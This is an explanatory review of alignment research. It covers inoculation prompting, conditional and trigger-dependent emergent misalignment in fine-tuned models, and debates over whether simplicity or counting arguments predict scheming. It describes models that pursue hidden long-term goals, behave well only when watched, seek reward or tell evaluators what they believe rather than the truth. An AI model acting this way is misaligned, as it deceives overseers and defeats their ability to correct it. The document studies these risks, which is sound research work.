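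In their simplest example, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model learned both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts had an instruction about capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish without using capitals.

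The researchers propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so there is less pressure on the weights to change. Blocking and gradient starvation work the same way. In a choice between two options, the push towards the correct one is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the instruction raises the probability that a model begins its answer in Spanish from 0.01 to 0.95, the push towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

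Tan's team tested this by first teaching a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the association. Adding an instruction is therefore not enough unless it brings out the trait.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly lowered it in models trained on insecure code, on answers that exploited flaws in a scoring system, or on unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction. A more specific instruction about subtle errors in code also worked, but a similar one that did not mention errors did not. So models can learn a narrow lesson without much broad misalignment on standard tests, although Zhang's team could not achieve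 this by changing the learning rate.

This fits the persona account well. If the prompt already asks for an evil assistant, the model can produce the insecure code without changing its usual character. The trait may remain, however, if the model has learned to connect it with the prompt.

### Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts

Dubiński and colleagues found that several methods that seem to cure misalignment leave what they call conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when a prompt described someone bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

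Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for each answer as a Python string (text inside a program), 25% were misaligned, and the figure was still 22% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. The harmless conversations had apparently taught the model to behave well mainly in contexts that resembled them.

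Training on good data afterwards was more effective. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time when asked to answer with a Python string. This was still about ten times its rate without that instruction.

The educational control had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on it behaved well on the standard questions, but when the researchers presented the questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. So the legitimate purpose did not always prevent misalignment, although Betley's original tests had suggested that it did.

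Inoculated models can be sensitive to prompts that seem harmless. After training on insecure code with the instruction to be evil, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when told to be a direct, honest assistant. The original model and one trained on secure code did not. In another test, researchers trained models on 90 personal questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When later tested without that prompt, most of the models never or almost never gave their name as Hitler, but they did so nearly every time when the prompt was included. They also gave that name in many answers when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

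The result depends on which model wrote the training answers. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers it had written under an inoculation prompt, it later gave misaligned answers 12% of the time under the same prompt. With answers written by another model, the figure was 22%. GPT-4.1 assigned higher probability to its own answers, so learning them should have required smaller changes to its weights. But training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not bring the same improvement.

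In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) investigated why some prompts bring the behaviour back. They inoculated two sizes of Qwen2.5 against five kinds of bad advice. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt (the instruction that precedes a conversation) and 48% of the time with the inoculation prompt. The researchers then measured how closely the model's internal activity under each of many other prompts resembled its activity during the inoculated training.

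This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with misalignment in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Similarity between the prompts' texts correlated less strongly, at 0.67 and 0.51. When the researchers instead inoculated models against writing in capitals, text similarity had no predictive value, while internal similarity still had correlations of about 0.9. Distance therefore seems to matter for when a suppressed trait returns, even if the trait is a persona. But the researchers did not change the internal activity directly, so they could not establish that the similarity causes the trait to return.

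## Whether simplicity can forecast the goals of more capable agents

Researchers have also used the simplicity bias to forecast which goals much more capable agents will acquire, before anyone has built them. The inference has three steps:

1. Training favours simple functions.
2. Some goals that earn full reward in training are simpler than the intended one.
3. Capable agents will therefore tend to acquire one of those simpler goals.

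There is good evidence that training favours simple functions, whether because they fill more of the space of possible weights or because gradient descent reaches them sooner. But that evidence concerns the whole function from a network's inputs to its outputs, and a goal is at most a small part of what determines that function. "Win at chess" is a short goal, yet the function that gives the best move in every position is very complicated, and a program that tries to lose would need nearly all the same machinery. To infer that training favours simple goals, one must therefore also assume that, of two equally capable agents, the one with the simpler goal computes the simpler function.

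*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives an example where simplicity plausibly predicts the goal a model acquires. "Follow instructions" has fewer conditions than "follow instructions in English", so a network may represent it more simply. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. By the same reasoning, a capable agent might acquire a goal with no time limit even if all its training tasks were short.

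However, they expect unintended goals mainly because they think agents will learn whichever goals correlate most consistently with reward, rather than because those goals are simple. Acquiring resources, for example, helps with many tasks. Supervisors with false beliefs may also reward convincing answers over true ones, and training would then favour the goal of being convincing even if it were more complicated than the goal of being truthful.

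Reward can shape an agent's behaviour without becoming its goal, as it did for the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun. An agent that pursued reward would do well at every task, but it would first have to represent the process that assigns reward, then act on that representation in ways that training reinforced. A capable language model could do this, and Ngo and colleagues list it as a risk, but the fact that reward is simple to describe does not mean that a model will pursue it.

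### Simple in which language?

To say that one goal is simpler than another, one needs a measure of simplicity. The usual choice is description length, K(x), the number of bits in the shortest program that produces x. This depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much: for any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

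The theorem holds because one can write a program in U that interprets programs written in V, and put it in front of the shortest V program for x. The interpreter has the same length whatever x is. For an object that takes billions of bits to describe, an interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters. For two short goals, it can reverse their order. Suppose c is 100 bits and the cleaning robot's two possible goals have these lengths:

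| Goal | Length in language U | Length in language V |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the lamp | 200 bits | 260 bits |
| Reach the dock | 240 bits | 180 bits |

Each length changes by only 60 bits, which the theorem allows. If every extra bit halved a goal's probability, the lamp would be about a trillion times as likely as the dock under U, but the dock would be more likely by an even larger factor under V. Two goals are certain to have the same order in both languages only if their lengths in one language differ by more than 2c, or 200 bits.

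*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) examines the same problem for a method of prediction that gives shorter programs a higher probability. After a row of ten zeros, most people expect another zero, and in Python the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by ones. But one can design a language in which the second program is shorter. As data accumulates, predictions based on different languages almost certainly converge. This convergence doesn't help the robot's engineer, who needs to know what the robot will do the first time the lamp and the dock are apart.

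Description length cannot be calculated in general, so anyone using this method has to approximate it, and Neth shows that the approximations lose the guarantee of convergence. Any computable method of this kind gives zero probability to some sequence that a computer could generate. Two methods may rule out different sequences, in which case they could disagree forever.

A forecast about a network therefore needs a measure of simplicity based on the network. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, mostly uses the number of weights a network needs to encode something. He says training might favour goals that are simple in this sense because they free weights that the network can use to earn more reward. He warns against using "simple" to mean only "likely", which would make it true by definition that training favours simple goals.

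### The cost of pointing to a concept

A human value such as honesty may be a simple goal for a capable language model, even though nobody can write a short program that defines it. The model needs to represent honesty anyway, to predict what people write and to infer what its trainers want. The goal's simplicity therefore depends on how much extra description it needs once the model has the concept. That may be no more than a pointer that selects the concept to guide the model's actions.

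Carlsmith estimates how many weights a model needs to point to a concept it already has. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵. Giving each one a different number takes 50 bits, so if each bit takes up one weight, an average pointer uses 50 weights out of a trillion. Even representing honesty from scratch would take a small share of the model. If 1% of the weights represent 10,000 concepts about as complex as honesty, each concept takes up about a millionth of the model. A complicated value therefore need not be hard to acquire, and a simpler proxy saves few weights. The multiple-choice maths experiments partly fit this account, since the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut.

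However, a model that represents honesty also represents flattery, profit and revenge, and can point to any of them just as easily. Emergent misalignment suggests that a little fine-tuning can select an unwanted character learned in pretraining. The pointer argument removes one reason to think that human values are especially hard to acquire, but it isn't evidence that they are easier to acquire than the alternatives.

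Carlsmith examines scheming, in which a model performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. He considers applying the simplicity argument to pointers, some of which are presumably shorter than others. Since many long-term goals could motivate scheming, one of them might well have a shorter pointer than any goal that would lead a model to behave well without scheming. He regards this as the strongest form of the argument, but notes that we can no longer judge by intuition which goals are simple. He also suspects that the differences in pointer length are too small to matter in a model with a trillion weights.

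Whether these differences in simplicity are too small to matter depends on why training favours simplicity. If it favours simple goals because they free weights for other uses, saving 20 weights out of a trillion is negligible. But training may be more like drawing weights at random from all the settings that earn full reward. If each extra bit in a goal's pointer halves the number of those settings that contain it, a pointer 20 bits longer makes the goal about a million times less likely. Carlsmith's estimate assumes the first mechanism, and the sampling experiments that support the second used networks far too small to contain pointers to concepts.

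Taken literally, the argument also predicts very strange goals. If "maximise hydrogen" had the shortest pointer, an agent trained to collect gold coins might end up maximising hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this. One could reply that concepts which mattered in training have shorter pointers, but then the intended goal and the reward would have short pointers too, since they mattered more than almost anything else. With this change, the argument favours goals close to the task, like reaching the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, over arbitrary ones.

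Scheming also takes extra computation, because the model has to work out that behaving well serves its long-term goal and watch for a chance to stop. Carlsmith supposes that a network can perform 10,000 sequential steps on each input and uses ten of them to decide to behave well. That is 0.1% of its steps, whereas a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its weights. He concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the savings from a simpler goal, though he calls this a toy calculation. A model with a memory, for instance, might not need to repeat the decision for every input. Considering all his arguments, he estimates the probability of scheming at roughly 25%, assuming that the model pursues goals coherently and understands that it is in training.

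### Counting possible goals

Much of the case for expecting scheming is that many different goals would lead a capable model to scheme, while few would give it a reason to perform well without scheming. What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument holds that schemers outnumber the other models that earn high reward, so training will probably produce a schemer. He puts more weight on a hazy version, which claims only that scheming deserves serious consideration until someone explains why training would avoid it. He is cautious because training may favor one kind of model. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he had dinner.

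Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. They describe an experiment in which networks learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the examples is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to new problems, yet the networks learned to generalise. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that do fail in this way, classifying nearly every training example correctly but doing no better than guessing on new ones. The weights of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope apply the same objection to the hazy version, and put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously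 at 0.1% or less.

Commenters on the essay, who credit the point to Evan Hubinger, argue that it should count settings of the weights rather than functions. Suppose a network's weights hold 100 bits. A general rule that needs 20 bits leaves 80 free to take any value, so 2⁸⁰ settings implement it. Memorising the examples might need 60 bits, which leaves 2⁴⁰ settings for every possible way of answering new problems. The general rule is then about a trillion times as common. Counting this way predicts that networks will generalise, as does an argument from simplicity.

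This supports counting as a method, but not the conclusion that schemers are likely. To count the settings that lead to each goal, one would have to know how many bits each goal takes up in the network, and nobody knows this for pointers. Once goals are weighted by how many settings lead to them, the number of wrong goals alone proves little. One of the replies compares this to a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong, but one can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

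The same discussion also covers CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in a small share of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. Countless odd goals would also have fitted those levels, but the agents did not learn them. The response is that the CoinRun agents were incapable of scheming. An agent that understood its training could earn full reward in any level while pursuing almost any long-term goal, so more varied levels would not favor one such goal over another. This is a real difference between the agents researchers have tested in games and those whose goals they want to forecast.

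Carlsmith notes that even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, 100 updates that each ruled out half of the remaining goals could be enough to overcome the difference. But an update can do this only if schemers earn less reward or have some other disadvantage, such as needing to do extra reasoning.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) argues that any count of possibilities depends on how one describes them. Its example is Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random. Picking an AI system's goals "at random" from all possible goals is similarly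 undefined until one specifies how training picks them.

A critic responds that friendly goals would be a tiny share of possible goals under almost any description that doesn't build in a lot of specific information. The post's author answers that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs often. Training, like evolution, supplies specific information. The author accepts that counting possible goals provides some evidence, but says this evidence weakens as the count departs from how developers actually train a system.

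### Whether a model has a goal to count

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that training could select from a long list. They see goals as descriptions of behaviour, and give the example of a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Its internal objective is to avoid lawsuits. A more thorough search would find plans that exploit flaws in its lawsuit predictor, such as cleaning the operating room forever without operating, but would not make the system scheme to prevent lawsuits, so knowing its internal objective would not tell us what it does.

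Defining goals by behaviour still leaves the problem of forecasting them. Belrose and Pope suggest predicting an AI's goals from the behaviour in its training data, but if the lamp is always above the dock, that data shows a robot reaching both. They acknowledge that it is an open question which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations, where the outcome would have to depend on an inductive bias.

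They argue that the known biases are evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn smooth functions, whereas a schemer must switch from good behaviour to bad in response to a subtle sign that nobody is watching. But how sharp a change is depends on how the network represents the input, as it did for odd and even numbers. If a model already represents whether it is in a test, changing its behaviour on that basis could be just as easy. Ngo and colleagues found that GPT-4 could identify news articles too recent to have been in its pretraining data, often from small clues such as a person's new job.

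### What the ambiguity proof leaves undecided

The impossibility proof by Friedl and colleagues does not appeal to simplicity, but it may not settle the matter. Its central step is to consider an agent that acts optimally for an unintended objective everywhere. If the training environment is ambiguous between that objective and the intended one, this agent also does perfectly in training, so a training method that doesn't favor some successful agents over others may return it.

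The proof shows that such an agent exists and that nothing in the training results excludes it. It does not give the probability of this outcome or identify which of the many possible objectives the agent would pursue. Under the proof's definition, a method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could return either. A method with a strong bias towards the intended goal would still count as indifferent if its developers did not know about the bias. The proof therefore concerns what developers cannot rule out, which could change if they learned about the bias.

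One of the paper's examples shows how hard it would be to forecast a model's goal from simplicity. A model learns to judge whether code is correct from labels supplied by an engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would think. These differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Predicting the engineer's opinion may not be more complicated than checking code, though it sounds that way, because a model pretrained on human writing may already represent what people tend to believe and could use that representation.

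The paper proves that if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will report the engineer's opinion. Reporting the truth then earns less reward, so the environment is no longer ambiguous and simplicity makes no difference to the result.

### What a useful forecast would state

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that no theory that data could prove wrong supports the claim that future AIs will have preferences very different from human ones. The same objection applies to forecasts based on simplicity if forecasters decide which goal was simple after seeing what the agent does. The opposite forecast, that training will produce the goals developers want because networks generalise well, can be just as vague.

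A forecast that someone could test would name the candidate goals before training, and say in what share of the training situations they lead to different actions. It would give a measure of how easy each one is for the particular network at the start of training. It would then predict how many agents, trained from different random seeds, will pursue each goal in a specified set of new situations. For the cleaning robot, the engineer might write:

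- The lamp and the dock are apart in 1% of training rooms.
- A small classifier reading the untrained network's activity needs 50 examples to locate the lamp and 2,000 to locate the dock.
- At least 70 of 100 trained robots will drive to the lamp in new rooms where the two are apart.
- If the lamp is dimmed until the classifier needs 2,000 examples for it too, fewer than 30 will.

The last prediction matters most because it tests whether ease of learning is the cause. If 70 robots still drove to the dimmed lamp, the engineer would have to give up her explanation, even though her first forecast was correct.

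A developer can rarely afford 100 training runs of a large language model, but could make the same kind of forecast about many short fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model. The measure of how easy a goal is to acquire would have to come from that model, since pretraining determines which concepts its goals can refer to. Anyone forecasting scheming would also need to specify what a schemer would do differently in a situation researchers can create, and explain why it would not recognise that situation as a test. Forecasters should also leave some probability for goals that nobody thought to list. For example, Langosco's team had to build special levels to learn that their agent was not heading for the wall.
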